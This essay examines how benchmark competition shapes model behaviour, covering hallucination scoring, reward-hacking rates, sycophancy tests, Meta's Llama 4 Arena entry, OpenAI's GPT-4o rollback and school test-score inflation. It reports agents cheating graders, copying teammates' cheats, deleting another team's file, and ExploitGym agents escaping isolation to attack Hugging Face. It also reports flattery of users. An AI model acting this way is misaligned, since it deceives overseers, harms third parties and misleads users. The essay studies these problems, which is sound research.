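More recent figures on output are plentiful but reveal little about how wordy models' replies to users are. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports that Gemini 4 Carbon produced about 123,000 output tokens per task in its October 2026 tests and Claude Opus 5.5 about 173,000, but most of these tests involve long reasoning or agents at work. The company also has a test of communication style, AA-PersonalityBench, which covers 30 personality traits and 21 measured characteristics. Running a test like this on each developer's old and new models would help show how their style has changed.

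The votes therefore show that longer answers tend to win, but not that released models' answers have steadily grown longer in response. Developers may have resisted the incentive, as the makers of several public reward models did when they tried to remove their models' preference for length.

### How often models guess

OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives results for two of the company's small reasoning models on the factual questions in SimpleQA. These results differ slightly from those Kalai and colleagues later published for o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, but the pattern is the same.

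| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |

The newer model's accuracy was two percentage points lower than o4-mini's, but its error rate was 49 points lower. It was right on 46 per cent of the questions it answered, compared with 24 per cent for o4-mini.

Accuracy benchmarks therefore did not prevent OpenAI from releasing a model that guesses much less. They may still have had some effect. GPT-5-thinking-mini gave more wrong answers than right ones, and it might have declined to answer even more often under a different scoring rule. The two models also differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what reduced the guessing.

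AA-Omniscience, a test by Artificial Analysis, discourages guessing on difficult factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. A model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right.

The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the rate is

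wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate's denominator includes only the questions the model failed to get right. A rate of 50 per cent therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of those questions, not that half of its answers are false.

The company's results page and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) give the following figures from around the end of October 2026. Those marked ≈ are calculated from the others.

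| Model | Right | Wrong, out of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | ≈4.5% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ≈65% | ≈17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | ≈22% | ≈70% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | ≈2% | 4% | 46 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also had a hallucination rate of 50 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate. Fable and Argon tie on net score because Fable gained 20 more points than Argon for right answers and lost 20 more for wrong ones. If the penalty for a wrong answer were three points instead of one, Argon would score about 42 and Fable about 2.

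The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. A model that gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines the other 40 has a rate of 20 per cent, because it answered 10 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it used to decline, it gets 80 right and still gets 10 wrong, but its rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50 per cent. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't know. The share of wrong answers among all questions is a better measure of how often a model misleads its users.

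The rates also depend on which questions the test includes. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published a month earlier, gives rates of 15 per cent for Argon and 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on the previous version of the test. On the new version, which removed questions that had become too easy, Argon's rate fell to 4 per cent, while Astra's barely changed. The gap between the two models is large on both versions.

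There is little sign that developers inflated these scores by training on the published questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. However, this comparison would not reveal training on the general format that both sets share.

The companies' relative positions have changed quickly. When the test began in November 2025, leading models scored slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Anthropic led at the time because its models had low hallucination rates, while OpenAI and xAI did well because their models were accurate. Less than a year later, Anthropic had the most accurate model and Google had the two with the lowest hallucination rates. The models and some of the questions had changed, but such a reversal is hard to explain by pressure that all the companies have faced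 throughout.

Some of that pressure discourages guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine tests in the company's headline ranking, so a developer can move up by making its model more cautious. Argon was 5 points less accurate on AA-Omniscience than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, an earlier Google model, but 23 points higher in the headline ranking. Artificial Analysis attributes Argon's gains to fewer hallucinations and better performance as an agent.

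### What the spread in cheating rates implies

Models also differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. In its test of reward hacking, Gray Swan gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. Faisal (2026) gives more of the results in a news report, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

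| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

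These developers compete on many of the same benchmarks, but the highest cheating rate among their models is nearly 80 times the lowest, and the rates for Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. This suggests that competition alone does not determine how much a model cheats. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1 per cent in Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 per cent in Opus 5.5 while the company was still competing.

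Developers' training choices probably explain much of the difference. In its evaluations, the UK AI Security Institute used a language model to check the full record of each model's reasoning and actions for cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes the institute's view that cheating is "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model". Those techniques include alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developer intends. GPT-5 models cheated mostly by attacking other systems and searching the internet, while Claude models cheated by getting around the restrictions of their test environment.

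However, competition could still be harmful despite this spread, because comparing developers cannot measure the effect of something they all share. If rivalry had doubled every model's cheating rate, the highest rate would still be nearly 80 times the lowest.

Developers also don't all face the same pressure. A company that trails its rivals, or competes on price with a small model, may gain more from a few extra points than the leader does. The high rates for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with those models having received less training against cheating. Twenty models from a handful of companies are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

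Benchmarks create an incentive to cheat when graders miss it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited each attempt. On average the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Some looked up published solutions online, and others read the answers from the test software's files. A developer that stopped its model from cheating could therefore lose a good part of the model's score on such a benchmark, unless the organizer checked how each model had passed.

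The strictest prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It reduced the overall cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. For four models, an instruction against cheating sometimes increased it.

Gray Swan's definition covers fooling a grader and, according to Faisal, also includes reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared storage area and deleted a large file that another team was using. That kind of carelessness doesn't improve a developer's leaderboard position, so the tracker is an imperfect measure of habits that benchmarks reward.

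The estimates are also imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the order among the best few models is uncertain. The gap between them and the lowest-ranked models is much too large to be due to chance.

A cheating rate measured in one setting may not describe how a model behaves in others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Agents were also given a new problem with no record of teammates' work. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

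Rejecting the cheat only partly worked. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34 per cent cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The same model could therefore look honest in Gray Swan's scenarios and cheat often as part of a team.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which should have had no contact with each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Four months later, OpenAI released the model with the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tracker. OpenAI may have fixed much of the problem by then, but a good result in 25 scenarios cannot rule out another incident on that scale.

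The tracker may change developers' incentives, because it gives customers a public ranking in which cheating lowers a developer's rank. Developers could respond by making their models more honest or by training them for the test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to make training for the test harder. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal reports that it pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

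### Why sycophancy scores can mislead

A ranking of models by sycophancy would complement these figures, but the usual tests measure several things at once. In most of them, the model answers a question, a scripted user objects, and the researchers count how often the model changes its answer. That count can depend as much on the wording of the objection as on the model.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) examines SycEval, a benchmark whose developers had reported that models give in more often when the user objects before the model answers (61.75 per cent on a set of mathematics problems) than when the user objects afterwards (56.52 per cent). But at the two mildest of the benchmark's four levels of objection, only the early objection named an alternative answer, so the comparison mixed the effect of timing with the effect of naming an answer.

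Gupta and colleagues tested the missing condition, a late objection that names an answer, on three small models with downloadable weights. Naming an answer made the models follow the user 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more often. When both early and late objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of the five comparisons, and the models gave in less when the objection came first. This agrees with Yao and colleagues' earlier finding that naming an alternative is especially persuasive after a model has answered.

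Even the formatting instruction affected how often models gave in. The researchers took a request to answer with a single letter out of the user's objection and put it, slightly reworded, in the original question. On the same 36 questions, this made one model give in 19.0 points more often and another 7.8 points less often. A benchmark with one fixed template could therefore rank two models differently depending on where the template places that request.

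Newer and larger models have similar problems. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 trials. In one set of questions, the model judged whether a person in a short story had acted wrongly. The user then either stated the opposite opinion or questioned the answer without offering another. To account for answers that would have changed anyway, Huang and Zhang subtracted the changes that occurred in matched control trials, where the user did not object.

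| Model | Extra changes when the user states the opposite opinion | Extra changes when the user mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 points | 4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 points | 4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 points | 21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 points | 15.2 points |

GPT-5-mini is far more sycophantic than Claude Haiku 4.5 by the measure in the middle column, but far less sycophantic by the measure in the right-hand column. The models ranked similarly across different wordings of a stated opinion, with an average correlation of 0.82, and across different wordings of a challenge, at 0.88. The average correlation between the two kinds of objection was −0.01. A developer could reduce one of these tendencies, leave the other unchanged, and truthfully report a lower sycophancy score.

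The mix of questions also affects the score. On the ten stories it was least sure about, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer 91.7 percentage points more often when a stated opinion contradicted it than in the control trials. The average over all 240 stories was only 25.5 points, because the model was certain about most of them. A test of clear-cut cases would make the same model look much firmer than a test of difficult ones.

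Huang and Zhang do not treat the stories' consensus moral judgements as the truth, so they do not count a changed judgement as an error. They also used arithmetic problems, which have known right answers. Under pressure, one model worked through the problem again and corrected its mistakes, while another abandoned right answers without showing any new calculation. Counting changed answers alone would classify both behaviours as sycophancy. A new release that changes its answers less often than the old one may therefore be less sycophantic, or it may be worse at correcting itself.

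## Two documented release decisions

Tests of released models show how the models behave, but not why companies released them. The decisions behind two releases in April 2025 are better documented, in company statements, press reports and an outside audit. Meta entered one version of a model on a leaderboard and released another to the public. OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that test users had liked, then withdrew it within days because it flattered people.

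### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two models from its Llama 4 family, with weights that anyone could download. Meta's launch post, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported that an "experimental chat version" of the larger model, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LM Arena. This put it second, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above GPT-4o.

Researchers who read the documentation closely noticed that the Llama 4 entry on LM Arena was not the version people could download. Meta had described the Arena entry in the small print as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). LM Arena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

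| Ranking | Version of Maverick | Place |
|---|---|---|
| LM Arena | Experimental | 2nd |
| LM Arena with style control | Experimental | 5th |
| LM Arena | Downloadable | 32nd |
| Epoch AI's index of benchmark results | Downloadable | 15th of 101 |

*Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025) reports that a model from the Chinese company Tencent ranked about seventh in mid-May, with 1356 points. A model in 32nd place was therefore probably at least 60 points below the experimental Maverick. On Arena's scale, a 60-point lead means winning about 59 per cent of the votes.

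LM Arena published the prompts, answers and votes from more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. That version's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. Users of the downloadable version soon noticed that it lacked this style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

Length and layout explain only part of the gap, because the experimental version still ranked fifth after style control adjusted for them. Voters may also have liked its tone, or it may have given better answers to the questions Arena's visitors ask.

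The downloadable version was a fairly capable model. On Artificial Analysis's index of standard tests, it initially scored 49, one point below GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research group was tracking at the time. Its 32nd place among the about 240 models on LM Arena that spring was a similar relative position. The experimental version's second place was higher than these results would suggest.

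Meta did not dispute that the two versions differed. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this chat-optimized version "also performs well on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He said that users were reporting uneven quality because outside services were still adjusting their software to the new models.

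The Verge noted that Meta had not explicitly broken LM Arena's rules. LM Arena's operators responded that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to tighten the rules.

The score was clearly misleading, because anyone who chose Maverick for its second place got a different model. The case is weaker evidence that competition changed a product, because Meta gave one version a manner that voters liked but did not give that version to the developers who downloaded Maverick. Some people may still have used something similar, since Meta also built Llama 4 into its assistant in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, but the launch post does not specify which version the assistant used.

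The evidence that rivalry influenced Meta is circumstantial. The Verge cites a report by The Information that Meta repeatedly postponed Llama 4 because it fell short of internal expectations. Those expectations had risen after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that attracted wide attention. Meta also put the Arena score among the main points of its announcement, so it evidently expected the ranking to impress people.

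LM Arena, now called Arena, has since closed this loophole. Its policy, updated in April 2026, requires a developer that wants a score before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

Ranking only released versions makes the scores more trustworthy, but it could strengthen the ranking's influence on products. In 2025 Meta could win votes with a chatty version and release a plainer one, but a developer that wants those votes now has to release the chatty version.

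### The 27 private versions

The experimental Maverick reached the leaderboard after an unusually large round of private testing. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues crawled about 5,800 Arena contests between January and March 2025 and recorded the models' answers about their identity. They traced 27 unreleased versions to Meta, all from March. Another 16 on Arena's separate image leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. They found 10 from Google and one from Reka, a small startup, but none from academic laboratories.

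Arena's operators confirmed that they had helped Meta with testing before the release, "like we have helped many other model providers", according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a report by the news site 404 Media.

A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score benefits from luck, through the winner's curse. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice, but their paper reports inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena replied that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A 100-point lead means winning 64 per cent of the votes, and an 11-point lead means winning less than 52 per cent.

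Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the 17-point difference was within the margin of error. With margins of about 20 points on each score, two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer that keeps only the better score benefits from this noise.

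Arena's stronger argument is that this kind of advantage doesn't last, because new visitors keep voting after a model's release and a lucky score drifts back towards its true level. Arena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

If voters truly prefer one version of a model, its lead will last as votes accumulate. Singh and colleagues submitted two different release candidates for a larger Aya model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. Some of that gap may also be luck. Arena sees private testing as a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. That is true if voters prefer the more accurate or useful version, but if they prefer the more flattering one, private testing will help developers find that version instead.

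The audit cannot show which of these happened at Meta. Singh and colleagues could count the private versions but could not see their final scores, and they did not compare the versions' styles. Maverick is therefore good evidence of large-scale selection, but not of selection for any particular disposition.

Developers also collect data through private versions. When Cohere ran three versions instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. Singh and colleagues' experiment with training on Arena conversations suggests that such data can be valuable.

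The auditors recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each developer to perhaps three versions at a time. Arena disputed that its policy favoured large companies. It replied that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that every developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models in 2025. Its revised rules, in LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, state explicitly that all developers may test multiple versions. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Arena was defending its own policy and several of the auditors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

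### How the GPT-4o update passed review

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. A week later, the company published an unusually detailed account of its mistake, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

For each update, OpenAI's engineers test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them in one model. During reinforcement learning, each answer is scored on several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The engineers decide how much weight each signal gets.

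The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction of the user's mistake 0.5 points higher than an endorsement, while the thumbs signal scores the endorsement 1 point higher. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the correction's combined score is higher by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points. If its weight falls to 60 per cent, the endorsement's combined score is higher by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1 points. Training then favours flattery, even though the primary signal still scores the correction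 higher.

The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels in use | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse, plus subjects such as suicide and health | No test for sycophancy |
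| A/B test on a small group of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because some testers had misgivings they could not quantify. It released the update because of positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

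This is stronger evidence about products than any of the experiments with small models, because about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. But it relies on OpenAI's own diagnosis, which the company called an early assessment. OpenAI's account doesn't compare models trained with and without the thumbs signal, or give a figure for how much more sycophantic the new version was. OpenAI had no launch test that would have measured the increase.

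### Return rates and the version called HH

Seven months later, the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that by April 2025 the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for the team in charge of the product.

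Engineers made many candidate versions of the April update, the reporters write, and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The clear winner in an A/B test of these finalists was a version known internally as HH. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

If this is right, user approval affected the update first in training, where the thumbs signal trained the model to please users, and again in the A/B test, which selected the candidate that pleased them most. Tests of ability had already narrowed the set of candidates, but they could not distinguish a helpful model from a flattering one.

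The two accounts differ on how clear the warnings were. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees said this team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review. In either case, OpenAI's managers knew about the doubts of some of their experts but gave more weight to users' reactions.

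The rollback didn't remove the problem entirely. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had by then acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to the Times, OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI thus kept a flattering model in use partly because of its skill at subjects that benchmarks measure, although the flattery did not cause the gains.

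### New checks, GPT-5 and the users who missed GPT-4o

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination and deception, as reasons to block a release even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model first. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to the Times.

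In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. The non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models that October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found that GPT-5 responded significantly better in simulated crises. It still responded poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

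These studies concern people in distress, so they do not measure sycophancy in ordinary use. Huang and Zhang's results for the smaller GPT-5-mini are less reassuring, because the model often abandoned its moral judgements when a user stated the opposite opinion.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases. Case reports alone also cannot show how much the chatbot's manner contributed.

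Many users disliked the change to GPT-5. Some found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let customers choose among personalities such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* also describes a return to a warmer tone. OpenAI told outside developers that on 16 February 2026 they would lose access to the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT.

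A warmer tone doesn't have to bring back sycophancy, but the users' reaction shows why developers may find it hard to make a model less agreeable. The company counts ratings and return visits from the same users who miss the old manner.

### Whether the GPT-4o update was benchmark competition

OpenAI was counting its own users' ratings and visits, which nobody outside the company could see, rather than scores on a fixed set of tasks, so this was not benchmark competition in the strict sense. OpenAI does not mention rivals in its two statements, and a company without any might have made the same mistake. In early 2023, within months of launching ChatGPT, OpenAI began to measure how often people used it.

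The case that benchmark competition gives models undesirable dispositions is stronger if competition for users' approval counts as part of it. A thumbs-up and an Arena vote both record whether someone liked an answer, so a model trained or chosen to do well on one will probably do well on the other.

GPT-4o was also competing on Arena. Singh and colleagues recount that an experimental Gemini model took first place in November 2024, a new version of GPT-4o overtook it six days later, and another Gemini model took the lead the next day. According to Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, the late March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached second place as soon as it appeared.

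Three weeks after the rollback, that version was still joint second, with 1405 points, in the table dated 18 May in *Hunyuan-TurboS*. Its date suggests that it was GG. If so, Arena's voters gave one of the highest ratings to a model that OpenAI's chief executive had called too sycophantic. They may have preferred it for reasons other than flattery, since the model had also improved at technical problems. OpenAI had also advertised "fewer emojis", whereas Meta's Arena entry used more of them.

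The best evidence of competitive pressure comes from later in the year. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Four employees quoted by the Times said he wrote that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Two months later, in his "code red" memo, Altman treated user feedback and the public leaderboard as parts of the same competition.

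Neither document explains the decision to release HH, which came months earlier. Showing that rivalry caused that decision would require records from April in which managers weighed the testers' doubts against, for example, a competitor's release. Anthropic's sycophancy test also shows that a company competing for users can still check for the problem. The update is therefore strong evidence that optimizing for approval can change a widely used product, but much weaker evidence that competitors caused the change. The October and December memos connect OpenAI's goals to its rivals more directly, but they don't show how the models changed as a result.

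## School accountability tests, score inflation and narrowed teaching

AI companies seldom explain a release decision as fully as OpenAI explained the GPT-4o update, and leaderboards for language models are only a few years old. American schools, by contrast, have been under pressure to raise test scores for decades. Researchers have studied how teachers responded, and in several places they have compared pupils' scores with results on a second test that nobody had prepared for. In the analogy with AI, the school corresponds to the developer and the pupil to the model.

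### Why a test is only a sample

In accountability testing, scores have consequences for schools, teachers or pupils. A pupil may have to pass to graduate, a teacher's pay may depend on the class's results, or newspapers may rank schools. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, trace the growth of the practice in the United States. By the end of the 1970s, at least 29 states had minimum competency tests, which typically decided whether a pupil could graduate. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required states to test reading and mathematics every year in most grades and to act against schools that kept missing their targets. According to Ho and Polikoff, such policies are partly meant to direct effort towards worthy goals, so a change in teaching is not in itself a sign that the policy has failed.

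Scores can become inflated because a test covers only a small sample of what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring Up*, Koretz (2008) imagines a magazine publisher who wants to hire student interns with strong vocabularies. The publisher can't test every word an applicant might know, so he picks 40 words of moderate difficulty. If he chooses carefully, the results give a reasonable estimate of who has the larger vocabulary. Koretz then imagines intercepting the applicants on their way to the test and teaching them those 40 words.

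Suppose there are 10,000 words of suitable difficulty, of which Anna knows 60 per cent and Ben 40 per cent. Without the lesson, Anna should get about 24 of the 40 test words right and Ben about 16. But Ben listens to the lesson and scores 38, while Anna picks up only half of the test words she did not know and scores 32. Ben now ranks first, although he has learned 22 words and still knows about 2,000 fewer than Anna.

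Koretz uses the 40-word example to show that scores can become inflated even when a test is well made and covers important material. Aligning tests with the official curriculum, as many policymakers have hoped to do, doesn't remove the problem, because an aligned test is still a small sample of that curriculum. In an interview with Education Week (2008), Koretz compared a test to a political poll. A candidate who knew which thousand people a pollster would call could visit them all and lead the poll without gaining many votes. Similarly, a test can leave out most of a subject with little harm as long as nobody has a reason to concentrate on the part it includes.

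### Reallocation, coaching and cheating

Koretz distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation. Teaching more, working harder and working more effectively normally lead to real learning, at least up to a point, while cheating does not. Reallocation, alignment (which Koretz regards as reallocation under another name) and coaching can produce real gains, score inflation or both.

Reallocation means moving class time, homework or good teachers towards what the test covers. If a test shows that pupils are weak at basic equations, their teachers should spend more time on equations. But scores become inflated when teachers take that time from other topics that also matter. Even then, pupils do know the tested material, just as Ben knows his 40 words.

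Coaching focuses on details of the test itself. A little of it can make scores more accurate, for example by showing young children how to fill in their first machine-readable answer sheet. But a pupil who learns to solve equations by crossing out unlikely options will not know how to solve them when no options are given. Coaching, unlike reallocation, can therefore produce scores that overstate what pupils know even about the material on the test.

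There is good evidence that teachers shift teaching time toward tested material. In Kentucky, a state testing programme introduced in the early 1990s rewarded schools whose scores improved and penalized those whose scores did not. Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, found that teachers reported broad changes to their teaching as well as focused test preparation. The teachers attributed the initial rise in scores much more to preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. Koretz told the education magazine Tes that teachers also admitted giving less attention to some parts of the curriculum to make room for what was on the test, an admission they had little reason to invent.

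In *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (2014), Jennifer Jennings and Jonathan Bearak examined individual questions from three states' mathematics and English tests. Some of the skills in the states' official standards came up every year and others never did, so a few standards accounted for a large share of the marks. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had carried more marks in previous years, as one would expect if teachers had noticed the pattern and taught accordingly. This is not proof, because good teachers might stress the frequently tested skills anyway.

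Schools also moved time between subjects. In a survey of school districts published by the Center on Education Policy in 2007, about 62 per cent said they had increased the time for English or mathematics in elementary schools since No Child Left Behind became law, and 44 per cent said they had cut time for other subjects or activities, such as science, social studies, art and recess. The survey had no comparison group of districts outside the law, but the shift is consistent with Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of how unmeasured work comes to be neglected.

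Their example of a teacher who neglects higher-order thinking also has a real counterpart. *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that early studies found teachers did not spend time on advanced skills when schools were judged only on simple ones. Such narrowing makes pupils' education worse even if every score is accurate. For example, if a school raises its mathematics score by dropping history, the score may still be a good measure of how well its pupils know mathematics.

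Cheating by teachers is harder to observe, because few will admit it in a survey. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched test records from Chicago's public schools for classrooms where scores jumped unexpectedly and answer sheets contained suspicious patterns, such as the same run of answers from many pupils. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary school classrooms each year, and found that its frequency responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

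These distortions have rough counterparts in model development. Reallocation resembles filling the training data with the kinds of tasks in a benchmark, and coaching resembles training on the benchmark's answer format or its grader's quirks. A teacher who leaks questions or corrects answer sheets is closest to a developer who trains a model on the test questions. A model that exploits a faulty grader is more like a pupil who cheats without the teacher's help.

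### An old test given again after four years

An audit test, which carries low stakes or none, can show how much of a gain on the accountability test is real. The comparison works best when the two tests cover the same subject and pupils try about equally hard on both.

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third-graders in a large, poor, unnamed urban district. The district used a commercial multiple-choice test until 1986, then switched to a similar one from another series, and teachers began preparing pupils for the new test. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

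The table shows results for the median school in grade equivalents, a scale that divides each school year into ten months. In the spring of third grade, the national average is about 3.7.

| Subject | Old test, 1986 | New test, first year | New test, 1990 | Old test given again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | – | 3.6 | 3.4 |

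In mathematics, published scores fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived, then climbed back to their 1986 level by 1990. On the old test, however, pupils in 1990 were about four months behind those of 1986. The gap between the two tests in 1990 was larger than the table shows, because the old test compared pupils with a national sample from seven years earlier, which was easier to beat. With newer norms, the median school scored 3.7 on the old test, six months below its result on the new one.

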